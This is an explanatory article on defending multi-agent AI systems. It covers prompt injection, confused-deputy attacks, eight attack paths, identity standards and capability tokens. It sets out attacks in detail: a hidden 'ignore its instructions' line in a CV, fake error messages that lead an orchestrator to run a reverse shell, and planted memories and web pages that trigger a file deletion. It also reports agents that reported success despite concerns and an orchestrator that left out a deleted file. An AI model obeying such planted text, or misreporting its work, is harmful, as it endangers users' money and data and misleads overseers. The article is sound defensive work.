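# Layered defences for multi-agent systems: identity, permissions, data flow, network and tracing

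## Networks of tool-using agents and how an attack moves through them

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that pass messages and work to one another. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as functions for searching a mailbox, querying a database, running a command or ordering a payment. These agents read a lot of text written by strangers and have permission to act, so a sentence planted in a web page or an invoice can lead an agent to transfer money. Engineers protect multi-agent systems with five layers of defence: proof of which agent is acting, limited and short-lived permissions, control over where data may flow, restrictions on network connections, and records that trace an action back to its causes.

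### Agents, orchestrators and delegation

In a simple agent, one model does all the reasoning. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how larger systems split the job between a planner, which breaks the user's task into steps, and an actor, which carries out each step. To update a file, for example, the planner works out the steps, and the actor calls a tool to read the file, generates the new content and calls another tool to write it. Most agents also have a memory, a store of notes and earlier results that the program feeds back to the model later, sometimes in a different session.

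In a multi-agent system, an orchestrator, itself an agent, splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents. This is called delegation, and it often gives the receiving agent authority too, such as the use of a password or the right to call a particular tool. The agents may also write to a shared memory that all of them can read. Some systems have no orchestrator and instead run their agents in a fixed order or let them talk as equals. Agents within one program count as separate because each can receive messages and act on its own, even if they all run on the same underlying model.

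Agents send each other status reports and error messages along with finished work. An orchestrator decides what to do next based mainly on those reports and error messages, so an attacker who can insert a convincing error message may be able to change what the system does without altering the work itself.

Two open standards now carry much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data sources. The A2A protocol lets an agent read another agent's published description of its abilities, called an agent card, and delegate tasks to that agent. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP development kits, and the Linux Foundation reported in April 2026 that more than 150 organisations supported A2A.

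### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text planted in something an agent reads that the model then follows as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the interview. The candidate never touches the recruiter's system, which makes this an indirect injection; in a direct one the attacker types into the system's own input. (David C, who publishes under that name, is a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and the piece dates from December 2025.)

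The weakness arises because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved document all reach the model as a single stream of tokens, or word fragments, and the model predicts each new token from everything before it. Nothing in that stream forces the model to treat some text as commands and the rest as content. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the resulting failure "instruction boundary collapse".

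Databases once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which text that a visitor typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database can never execute the text. David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix. Developers can train a model to prioritise real instructions, or they can mark untrusted passages, but both methods add a distinction between instructions and other text that the underlying technology does not make.

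*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by researchers from the security firm Gray Swan AI, Meta and other institutions, reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) worked, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Later models do better. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 withstood the attacks in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios, while in Gray Swan's more general test attackers had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

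Such figures are less reassuring when an attacker can try many times, and sending mail costs almost nothing. At the competition's best rate of 0.5%, a thousand attempts would produce about five successes, and an attacker may need only one.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew this pattern long before language models existed. Someone who lacks the authority to do something tricks a program that legitimately has it into doing it for them. The program is called a confused deputy. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells the story behind the name, a story he calls "nearly true", from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

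Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The operators gave the compiler permission to write files there so that it could record statistics on how people used the programming language. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named (SYSX)BILL, the company's billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

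Hardy finds a problem with each of the obvious repairs. Checking for the name of the billing file would leave the other sensitive files in the directory exposed. Banning writes to the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. The output code had been correct when it was written and became wrong only when somebody added the licence. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file grew until they needed fourteen logical operators. Hardy concludes that the compiler held authority from two sources and had no way to specify which one to use for a given request. His remedy is the capability, a credential that both identifies the file and permits writing to it.

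An agent that reads a company's mail is in a similar position to the compiler. It acts with the company's authority while taking names, account numbers and requests from anyone who writes in. Its position is worse in one respect, because Tymshare's programmers could change the compiler to use the right authority for each file. A language model can't reliably tell whose instructions it is reading, since everyone's words arrive in the same stream. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy".

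### Designing for a hijacked agent

If nobody can guarantee that a model will resist an attack, the defences must still work when it fails to. David C says designers should assume, as the worst case, that an attacker can do anything they could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The layered defences rest on this assumption. An agent is hijacked when an attacker controls its model's output, though its software and credentials are unchanged. Even a fully hijacked agent must be unable to exceed the authority its operators gave it.

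If an agent may be compromised, its limits have to be enforced outside the model. A rule in the agent's prompt ("never pay more than 5,000 euros") is only text, and an attacker's text can override it. The same rule in a separate program that every payment must pass through applies even when the attacker controls the model's output. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) applies this to tools: if infrastructure outside the model enforces the list of tools each agent may call, even a completely compromised agent cannot call a tool that is missing from its list.

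Under this definition, a hijacked agent can still do harm within its authority. For example, an agent allowed to pay suppliers can pay the wrong account. The definition also assumes that the attacker acts only through the model's output. An attacker who runs their own code on the agent's machine, or who has stolen a copy of its credential, can do things that limits on the model's tool calls don't prevent.

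### Eight paths through a network of agents

A hijacked agent is a local problem when it works alone, but in a network its output becomes another agent's input, and the second agent may hold permissions that the first lacks. In *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and sorted the attacks into eight recurring routes ("SoK" stands for systematisation of knowledge, a kind of survey common in computer security). Each route begins with the attacker's position. The attacker may be an outsider who controls some content the system reads, an authorised user, or someone who controls one or more member agents or shared infrastructure such as the message router. The attack then crosses one or more boundaries, for example when an agent accepts a message, reads shared memory or uses delegated authority, and ends in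 a failure of the system as a whole.

| Path | Typical starting position | How the attack moves | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission and compositional injection | Outsider or user | Inputs that each look acceptable become harmful once agents combine them | Corrupted group decision, or authority used beyond its purpose |
| Propagation and persistence | Outsider or member agent | Planted text spreads through messages and memory and outlives its source | Loss of containment |
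| Routing and role manipulation | Member agent or infrastructure | The attacker changes who receives a message or which agent does which job | Loss of containment, corrupted decision or misused authority |
| Adversarial coordination | Member agent | Colluding or persuasive agents sway a vote or a debate | Agreement that is no longer independent evidence |
| Steering through peers or stored state | Member agent | Messages and stored notes redirect another agent's objective | Departure from the authorised goal |
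| Information leakage between agents | User, member agent or infrastructure | Protected data travels through internal messages, memory or tools | Breach of confidentiality |
| Delegation and authority escalation | Outsider or member agent | Trusted agents hand a request on until it reaches a privileged tool | Authority used beyond its purpose |
| Interference with shared resources | Member agent or infrastructure | One agent blocks or exhausts something the others need | Loss of service |

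Yang and colleagues found little direct work on steering or shared resources, and far more on propagation and collective manipulation. An attack can combine several paths. For example, it can enter as an innocent-looking document, stay in memory and reach a privileged tool days later. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested the memory step, with ten trials for each combination of model and attacker's goal. Planted memories never got GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus to give away credentials. They did get GPT-5.5 to favour a chosen brand in every trial, but never Opus, so a model's resistance to one goal does not reliably predict its resistance to another.

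An attack in an outside document can reach a privileged tool through delegation and authority escalation. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) gives an example. A user asks the system to show the contents of a file, perhaps a saved email attachment, and the orchestrator sends a file-reading agent to open it. The text inside imitates an error message, with a notice that access is denied and an instruction to run the file as a Python program to receive a key. The file-reading agent returns this text as its result. The orchestrator treats the instruction as a way around the error and tells the code-running agent to run the file. The program inside opens a reverse shell, a connection from the user's computer over which the attacker can type commands.

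Each step would pass a local check. The user did ask for the file, the error report came from an agent the orchestrator trusts, and the orchestrator is authorised to order the program to be run. By the time the request reaches the one agent that can do real damage, its origin is no longer visible. Triedman and colleagues describe this as laundering, because the attacker's instruction arrives as the trusted output of a trusted agent. Detecting the violation requires tracing the command back to the file.

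### How often the attack gets through

Triedman and colleagues tried the attack on three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. In the main experiment, a user asks the system to visit a web page, and the page leads it to download and open a malicious file. The team tested three styles of fake error message and two wordings of the user's request, and ran every combination ten times. Averaged over the models, the malicious code executed in 45% to 64% of runs, depending on the framework and the type of orchestrator. Three prompt-injection templates from earlier research succeeded at most 1% of the time. The researchers treat their attack as distinct from prompt injection because it targets the coordination between agents. In the wider sense of the term, it is still prompt injection, since a model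 acts on planted text.

When a user asked outright for the malicious code, systems built on GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. When the same request was disguised as an error report from a web page, they executed the code in 58% to 90% of runs. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the reverse shell and wrote warnings into the code. It then reported success to the orchestrator, which was not told of these concerns and ordered the code to run.

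Paul and Nandy built a six-agent system that analyses financial filings, in which an orchestrator directs agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They attacked it along 14 routes with 50 payloads each. Injection through tool output made an agent exceed its permitted scope in 43% of attempts, compared with 31% for injection through messages between agents, 28% for attacks on the orchestrator's coordination, and 19% for injection through the user's own input, the best-studied route. These rates reflect a determined attacker, because Paul and Nandy reworked payloads that failed in early rounds and reported the highest rate among three models for each route.

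All of those models are several generations old, and today's would probably do better on the same tests, but newer models still fail in recognisable ways. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which MiniMax-M3 orchestrated agents built on MiniMax-M2.5. The user wanted Python advice from a local page, which contained a planted instruction to delete a file. One agent fetched the page and deleted the file. A second agent, assigned to verify the first one's work, also fetched the page, confirmed the title, the headings and all nine topics, and carried out the same deletion. The orchestrator accepted both reports, and its final answer did not mention the missing file. A single case cannot show how often this happens, but it does show why having a second agent check the work adds little protection when that agent reads the same poisoned page.

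A failure in a multi-agent system does not prove that having many agents caused it, as Yang and colleagues insist, since the same model might have failed alone. Testing for this requires holding the task fixed and changing only the arrangement of agents. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-4o on 100 harmful browser tasks. The user was the attacker, so the experiment tested the effect of structure but did not directly test attacks through planted text. A lone agent completed 10% of the tasks. An orchestrator with four specialists, each able to perform only one kind of browser action, completed 31%, and refusals at the planning stage fell from 75% to 45%. An agent told only to click a button has little chance of noticing what the click is for. But an orchestrator with a single general-purpose helper completed only 5%, fewer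 than the lone agent. Dividing the work can therefore weaken or improve a system's judgement, depending on how it is divided.

Planted text does not always spread. In the group chats that *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) tested, injection mostly failed, and on one occasion when an agent did reveal a secret, the other two did not repeat it. Over A2A, one prompt failed in all five trials, then succeeded in three of five when the testers repeated it up to 15 times. These samples are tiny, but like the larger studies, they suggest that much of an attacker's success comes from persistence.

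### An invoice system and four attacks on it

Suppose a company uses a network of four agents to pay its smaller invoices. The orchestrator has a standing instruction to pay approved invoices under 5,000 euros and mail a summary to the finance lead. A mail reader opens the mailbox and its attachments. An accounts agent can order transfers and read the supplier ledger, which holds names, bank details and past payments. A report agent writes and mails the summary. Normally, when an approved invoice for 4,200 euros arrives, the mail reader extracts the details and the orchestrator passes them to the accounts agent, which pays the invoice. The report agent then tells the finance lead.

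In attack (a), the emailed invoice gives new bank details for a real supplier. The mail reader copies the account number accurately, the amount is under the limit, and the accounts agent sends 4,200 euros to the attacker. The invoice need not contain any instruction. Kim and colleagues list false data of this kind, including attacker-supplied values for financial parameters, separately from prompt injection, and a model that never obeyed a planted command could still act on the false data. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar attack. The user tells an agent to look up a cancellation code in the recipient field of a scheduled payment, and the attacker has filled that field with a fake system error that recommends a "preventative" transfer. In both cases the agent was right to read the field, but it should not have let the contents determine where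 money goes.

Attack (b) is a true injection, in which text in the invoice asks for the supplier ledger to be mailed to an outside address, perhaps "for reconciliation". The mail reader includes the request in its notes, the orchestrator asks the accounts agent for the ledger, and the report agent sends it. The mail reader cannot open the ledger and the accounts agent cannot send mail, so the leak depends on every agent doing its normal job. David C relays a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. This rule would stop the attack, but applied strictly it would also stop the company from paying its suppliers, because the system exists to act on invoices and every invoice comes from an outsider.

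In attack (c), the attachment contains code that opens its own network connection when it runs on the mail reader's machine, as the reverse shell did in the experiments of Triedman and colleagues. From then on, the attacker needs no tool calls or cooperation from any agent.

In attack (d), someone copies the accounts agent's token, the credential it presents when it orders a payment, and replays it from another machine. The attacker might get the token from a log file that should not have recorded it, or from the code in attack (c). The bank interface then receives a request that appears to come from the accounts agent, although the agent may be idle and working correctly.

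The five layers of defence each settle a different question about such a system:

- Proof of identity: which program is making this request, and is it running where it should be?
- Limited, short-lived permissions: may that program take this particular action, for this task, at this moment?
- Control of data flow: where did the values in the request come from, and who may receive the data that goes out?
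- Restriction of network connections: which addresses may anything on this machine reach, whatever code happens to be running there?
- Tracing: which inputs, messages and delegations led to this action?

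## Proving which agent is acting

In attack (d), the bank interface receives a payment order that appears to come from the accounts agent. If the company's agents share an API key, the bank can't check whether that agent sent the order, and its log can't show which agent did. An API key is a secret string that a program includes in each request, and the service accepts any request that contains it. Shared keys also tend to stay valid for a long time, because replacing one means updating every program that uses it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity".

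*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey by the software company Gravitee in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% gave agents identities of their own. Others let agents use an employee's login. The organisations reported 82% confidence that they could govern their agents, but on average they monitored or secured only 47.1% of them. Gravitee sells tools for managing this kind of access, so it has a commercial interest in reporting this gap.

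The alternative is a workload identity, a cryptographic identity that an issuer gives to a running program after checking where and how it runs.

### Issuing an identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for workload identities, and SPIRE is its reference software. Each program gets a name made up of a trust domain (the group of systems that rely on the same issuer) and a path such as "accounts-agent". Anyone can copy a name, so the program also needs a key pair. It signs messages with the private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the public key can check those signatures but cannot forge them.

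The accounts agent would get its identity in five steps:

1. An administrator registers the name, along with the properties a program must have to receive it. These might include the user account it runs under and a fingerprint of its packaged software.
2. The SPIRE server, which is the issuer, checks the machine. A SPIRE helper program on that machine supplies evidence of where it is running, such as a statement signed by the cloud provider.
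3. The accounts agent starts and asks the helper for an identity, without presenting a password. The helper finds out from the operating system which process is asking and compares its properties with the registered ones.
4. If they match, the server signs an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document), which contains the name, the public key and an expiry time.
5. Before the SVID expires, SPIRE replaces both the document and the key pair.

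Engineers call the checks in steps 2 and 3 attestation. They stop an unrelated program on the same machine from getting the accounts agent's identity just by asking for it. They also remove the need for a program to hold one secret to unlock the store where its others are kept. Otsuka and colleagues note that version 1.21 of HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used store for passwords and keys, accepts an SVID directly in place of that first secret.

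Automatic renewal matters because companies have so many machine identities. One analysis that Otsuka and colleagues cite covered 27 million of them and counted 144 for every human identity. Automatic renewal also limits the damage from theft. If an attacker copies a one-hour SVID and its private key twenty minutes before it expires, the attacker can use it only for those twenty minutes, even if nobody notices the theft, whereas a stolen API key works until somebody cancels it. To retire an agent, the operator can stop renewing its identity. Renewal doesn't help if the attacker is still on the machine when it happens and can copy the new key as well.

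### Mutual TLS between two agents

TLS is the protocol that encrypts connections to websites. Normally only the website proves its identity, but in mutual TLS both sides do. When the orchestrator connects to the accounts agent, the accounts agent sends its SVID and signs part of the exchange with its private key. The orchestrator checks that the SVID was signed by an issuer it trusts, has not expired and carries the expected name, and that the signature on the exchange matches the public key in the SVID. The orchestrator then proves its identity in the same way, and the two sides encrypt everything that follows.

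The private key never crosses the network, so an attacker who records the whole exchange still cannot impersonate either agent. SPIFFE also defines a token form of SVID, the JWT-SVID, which lacks this protection because anyone who holds the token can use it. Its short lifetime only limits how long a stolen token works.

Mutual TLS also covers only one connection. Companies often put a gateway between their agents and outside services, and the gateway ends the agent's connection and opens its own to the service. The bank interface would then receive the gateway's identity instead of the accounts agent's. To fix this, the agent can sign a small proof for each request, containing the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number that lets the recipient reject repeats. The proof passes through the gateway intact. Sender-constrained tokens, which work only for the program that can prove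 it holds a particular key, apply the same idea to permissions.

According to Otsuka and colleagues, the payments company Block already uses SPIFFE in production, along with per-request proofs and OAuth, a common protocol for giving programs limited access to an account.

### Tying an agent to its owner

An SVID identifies a program, but a bank may also want to know whose program it is. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, has a working group on this kind of identity called Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), which is extending the SPIFFE model beyond a single implementation. Progress is slow, and API Evangelist, a site that follows such standards, counted eight revisions of the group's architecture document since April 2024 but no finished standard. In September 2026 the group was still discussing final comments on its draft for signing web requests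 (IETF, 2026).

The draft by Pieter Kasselman and colleagues applies this work to AI agents. It describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a framework for combining existing standards, and defines no new protocol. Kasselman and the other authors work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta. At a June meeting, recorded in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Kasselman argued that "AI is software - we are not starting from scratch."

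At the IETF's July meeting, one participant objected that the draft conflated definitions, and another doubted that every agent is a workload, since some have only a client name and a password. The group has since adopted the draft and replaced the version by Kasselman and colleagues with one it controls, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which is still far from being an approved standard. The draft also competes with many other proposals. A participant in another working group used Claude to count recent proposals on agents and delegation and found 32 in six months, according to the IETF (2026) minutes.

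AIMS keeps the agent's identity separate from the user's. When an agent acts for somebody, it presents an OAuth token with one field for the agent and another for the person. Ni and Liu (2026), in the draft *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, propose putting both into the identity itself. Their "dual-identity credential" contains the names and public keys of an agent and its owner, who may be a person, an organisation or an automatic approval system. A company network could use this credential to recognise an agent as belonging to Alice in research and give it more access than a guest. (Otsuka and colleagues mistakenly attribute the credential to AIMS.)

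Ni and Liu, who work at Huawei, describe three ways for the owner to approve the credential. In the first, the agent asks its owner for a signature and takes the signed request to the issuer. This works offline, but a hijacked agent could persuade its owner to approve something harmful. In the second, every request passes through the owner's gateway. That suits a large company, but anyone who breaks into the gateway can forge approvals for all the agents behind it. In the third, the issuer contacts the owner directly, so the agent never carries the approval. The latest version of their draft had an expiry date of 1 September 2026, and the WIMSE group had not adopted it.

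### Agents from different organisations

A company can run one issuer for all its own agents. But if a supplier's agent sends invoices directly to the company's orchestrator, the two share no issuer.

The A2A protocol partly addresses this problem with the agent card, which gives an agent's name, address and skills and explains how callers should authenticate. The publisher can sign the card. A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key published the card and that nobody has altered it since, but the claims on it may still be false, because no outside party has to check them. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security firm Trustwave, which found that a malicious agent could use the skills listed on its card to win most of the available tasks without faking its identity.

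Another approach uses decentralised identifiers (DIDs) and verifiable credentials. A DID is a name that its owner creates without a central authority, and it leads to a public document containing the owner's public keys. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the holder of a DID, for example that an agent belongs to a certain supplier. Anyone can create a DID, so the useful information is in the credentials.

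AgentDID is a working system of this kind that records its identifiers on the Ethereum blockchain. Each agent has an everyday key for signing, and a separate administrative key controls changes to its public document. Before issuing a credential, an issuer confirms who created the agent, tests its tools and may run benchmarks. The issuer also checks which model the agent uses by asking it for some text and looking for that model's watermark, a statistical pattern hidden in the wording.

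When two agents meet, the first sends the second a random number. The second signs this number together with its credentials and sends everything back. The first agent looks up the second's public key, checks the signature and the number, and confirms that each credential names the second agent, has not expired and comes from an issuer on the first agent's trusted list.

In 100 registrations on an Ethereum test network, Xu and colleagues found that creating an identity took 15.37 seconds on average and would have cost about $0.88 on the main network. Proving an identity took about 6.5 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the blockchain. The full procedure, which also tests whether the agent is working properly, took about 13.5 seconds, and this barely changed when the number of pairs of agents working at once rose from one to fifty. An orchestrator that checked three agents one after another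 would wait about 40 seconds. That may be acceptable before a long contract between companies, but it is a long delay when handling a 4,200-euro invoice. Fifty pairs is also a small test for a system whose designers ask how to manage "millions of AI agents".

### Central and decentralised issuers

Xu and colleagues object that central issuers tie an agent's identity to one platform and become a bottleneck when many agents authenticate at once. The first objection is sound. The second applies less to SPIFFE than to older login systems, because two agents with SVIDs can check each other using public keys they already hold. They need the issuer for renewals but not for every connection, whereas blockchain queries take up most of AgentDID's authentication time.

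A central issuer can inspect the process it is giving an identity to, and its operator can cut off an agent quickly. The main drawback is that whoever controls the issuer can create a valid identity for any agent in the trust domain.

Agents with decentralised identifiers don't need a common issuer of names, but they still have to trust credential issuers. The security proof for AgentDID assumes that issuers behave correctly, and every agent needs a list of the ones it trusts. Otsuka and colleagues note that somebody still has to coordinate the registries, the trust rules and the lists of cancelled credentials.

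A decentralised identifier (DID) also does not show that its holder is unique. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns of Sybil attacks, in which one operator poses as many independent agents to manipulate markets or reputation systems. At AgentDID's prices, a thousand identities would cost about $880. An issuer could refuse credentials to the extra agents, but that defence relies on the issuer's judgement rather than on the DID.

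For a company and its regular suppliers, it may be enough for each organisation to run its own issuer and publish the issuer's keys. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, Anthropic, 2026) proposes something similar for platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform signs statements about each customer's agents, and an outside service decides once whether to trust that signer. Each agent has an opaque identifier that the platform never reuses, so a new agent cannot accidentally receive an old agent's permissions. Decentralised identifiers make more sense when agents need to interact but their owners have no such arrangement.

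### A hijacked agent has a valid identity

None of these systems detects the leak in attack (b), because every agent that helps send out the ledger proves its identity correctly. Otsuka and colleagues write that today's methods authenticate the "container", which is the running program, but not the "content", which includes the model, its instructions and its planned actions.

AIMS limits what the attacker gains by forbidding a language model access to the agent's credentials, so the attacker cannot use the model to obtain a private key. The surrounding program holds the key and signs requests for the model, but a hijacked model can still send the program a harmful request to sign. In *Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)*, a comment on the draft, Bu (2026) suggested separating the part of an agent that plans from the part that uses credentials, so that the credential-using part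 could apply its own narrower rules even when planted text has misled the planning part.

Some designs try to include more of the agent in its identity. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal that puts a fingerprint of the model and its software version into the DID document, so that swapping the model invalidates the identity. This would catch a substitution but not prompt injection, which changes neither the model nor the software. AgentDID instead compares two agents' records of their conversation. Each agent computes a fingerprint of its own record, and a mismatch shows that one of them has lost or changed something. The fingerprints will still match if both records contain the planted instruction.

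### Sub-agents and shared processes

It is also harder to tell which agent is acting when agents create other agents. At the IETF's July meeting, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use the credentials of the orchestrator that started them, so every request seems to an outside service to come from the orchestrator. Another participant asked how the sub-agents could share a credential that requires proof of a private key. One way is to run them inside the orchestrator's program, which holds the key and signs for all of them.

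SPIRE also cannot distinguish between agents that run as one process, because it checks processes and the operating system treats the whole group as one program. If the company ran its mail reader and accounts agent in one process, the bank could not use mutual TLS to determine which of them was making a request. To distinguish them, the company would have to run them as separate processes with separate registrations.

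Giving every sub-agent its own identity also adds overhead. AIMS requires exactly one identifier for each agent, and requires issuance to keep up as agents appear and disappear. With a local SPIRE server, this mostly takes enough capacity and careful registration. With AgentDID, a sub-agent that finishes its work in ten seconds would be gone before the blockchain had confirmed its identity.

### What attestation rests on

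An identity is only as reliable as the checks made before the issuer signed it. In attack (c), the planted code runs on the mail reader's machine, perhaps under the same user account and inside the same software package. If those are the registered properties, the code will pass SPIRE's checks and may receive a genuine SVID. An attacker who controls the operating system can also falsify the information the helper relies on.

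Stronger evidence can come from a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operating system cannot read. The environment can prove to another computer which code it has loaded. AIMS allows this evidence but does not require it. It also lists "operator assertions" as an acceptable signal, and these may amount to the operator's word. Two agents can therefore present similar credentials after very different checks, so a cautious recipient needs to know the issuer's policy as well as its key.

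Hardware evidence has its own weaknesses. At the July meeting, Tirumaleswar Reddy pointed out that attestation built into TLS stops at a proxy, and proposed carrying the evidence in the web request instead. Another participant objected that the evidence must be linked to the particular session, because the lack of such a link had already caused a published vulnerability. The participant added that attestation systems had many other serious vulnerabilities. Even flawless attestation would not reveal that an agent had been hijacked, because it only confirms that the right code is running, and a hijacked agent still runs that code.

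### Accountability and privacy

When an unknown agent causes harm, the victim often cannot find out who runs it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that many such agents use a model hosted by a large vendor, yet victims cannot identify the account behind them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

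One way to prove which agent is acting is to register every agent to a named person or company. This reveals little about the owner of the invoice system, a business whose name is already public. But when someone's personal agent books medical appointments or compares loans, every service it contacts could learn who they are. Even if the name is hidden, the record of when the agent proved its identity, and to whom, can still reveal a pattern of behaviour.

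*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national system in China that tries to keep agents' owners anonymous to businesses but traceable by the authorities. A person first proves their identity to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security, including a face check. The ministry gives a second agency, the State Information Center, a reference number for the person but not their name. The person then registers each agent's public key with the Center, which issues a credential confirming that a verified person owns the agent.

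A business that receives the credential learns neither the owner's name nor the reference number. To identify the owner, a legal authority must first compel the Center to reveal the agent's reference number, then compel the ministry to match it to a person. He and colleagues call this split-knowledge binding. The paper acknowledges that the split is organisational rather than mathematical, so a state that controls both agencies could combine their records.

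Some privacy is lost even without a trace. The Center can see that several agents belong to the same person, though not who that person is. A business can link all the calls that one agent makes to it. Sub-agents that share their parent's connection to the system also share its key, so a trace cannot distinguish between them, which limits accountability.

He and colleagues compare this design with two others. Under the European Union's digital identity wallet, people decide what to reveal each time, which protects them from the state but lets them refuse to reveal anything. In a threshold system, several parties each hold part of a cryptographic key, and enough of them must cooperate before anyone can be traced. He and colleagues concede that this gives the best protection against abuse, but argue that the state would probably choose the parties anyway. They would choose between the designs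 based on whether people have more to fear from companies or from the state. Where courts cannot restrain the tracing authority, they advise "do not deploy escrow here". They leave open whether China meets that condition.

The paper appeared before the system's planned launch in the third quarter of 2026 and contains no measurements. Two of its four authors work at agencies that help run the system, so it is best read as the designers' account of what the system should do. Binding was voluntary at the time of writing, but services can require the credential, and the pressure to register would grow as more services did so.

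A successful trace may also find the wrong person. One risk that He and colleagues mention is straw owners, who register agents on behalf of someone else. If an attacker has hijacked an honest person's agent, the trace leads to that person, who may be a victim too.

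## Passing limited, short-lived authority from agent to agent

A valid identity lets the bank interface confirm that the accounts agent sent a payment order, but whether the agent may send 4,200 euros to this particular account this morning depends on its authority. The agent gets most of that authority from other agents in the network. The second layer of defence limits how much authority one agent can pass to another and how long it lasts, so that a hijacked agent or a thief gains as little as possible.

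### Access lists and capabilities

Most systems record permissions in access control lists, which state who may use each resource and how. The bank interface's list might have an entry that lets the accounts agent order transfers. When an order arrives, the interface checks the sender's identity, finds the entry and pays. With capabilities, the agent instead holds a credential for a particular action and presents it with the request.

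*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access lists and capabilities differ in how permissions change and in how programs use them. Many textbooks treat the two as the same table of permissions, read by column or by row, but that table only records who can do what at one moment.

Under an access list, authority is "ambient", which means a program uses its authority without choosing it. The accounts agent has one standing permission to make transfers, which applies to every order, whatever text prompted it. Hardy's compiler had the same problem. With capabilities, the agent has to present a specific token for each request. If every token covers one invoice, the agent has no token for an order to pay some other account. This works only if the program around the model ties each token to its task, because a program that tries all its tokens until one succeeds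 has recreated ambient authority.

Access lists also need an up-to-date entry for every program that may make a request. An administrator can maintain these entries for employees, but hardly for sub-agents that exist for ten seconds. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) prefer capabilities for this reason in their Accenture Labs proposal, *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*. An orchestrator can start a sub-agent and hand it a token without anyone editing a list.

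Miller and colleagues make their strongest claims about operating systems and programming languages in which a program can pass a capability only to programs it can already reach. A network token, by contrast, is a string of characters, so anyone who obtains it can copy it and send it anywhere. It therefore needs extra protection against theft.

### A macaroon for one invoice

A macaroon is a capability token whose holder can add restrictions, called caveats, before passing it on. In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) built the token from HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Someone without the key can't feasibly calculate the code for a new message or work out the key from a code.

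Suppose the bank interface has a secret key K and issues a macaroon to the orchestrator. It picks a random identifier and calculates a first code:

s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

Each caveat then produces a new code, with the previous code as the key:

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, caveat i)

For the 4,200-euro invoice, the chain might look like this:

| Added by | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Bank interface | Identifier | s₀ = HMAC(K, id) |
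| Bank interface | Operation is a transfer | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, caveat 1) |
| Bank interface | Amount at most 5,000 euros | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, caveat 2) |
| Orchestrator | Amount at most 4,200 euros | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, caveat 3) |
| Orchestrator | Payee is the supplier's account in the ledger | s₄ = HMAC(s₃, caveat 4) |
| Orchestrator | Time is before 10:05 | s₅ = HMAC(s₄, caveat 5) |

A macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats in readable form and only the last code. The orchestrator receives s₂ and can use it to add caveats without contacting the bank interface. It then sends the accounts agent all five caveats and s₅, but not s₂.

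When the payment order arrives, the bank interface looks up K, recalculates the chain and compares the result with s₅. It then checks the order against every caveat. A transfer of 4,200 euros to the right account at 10:02 passes.

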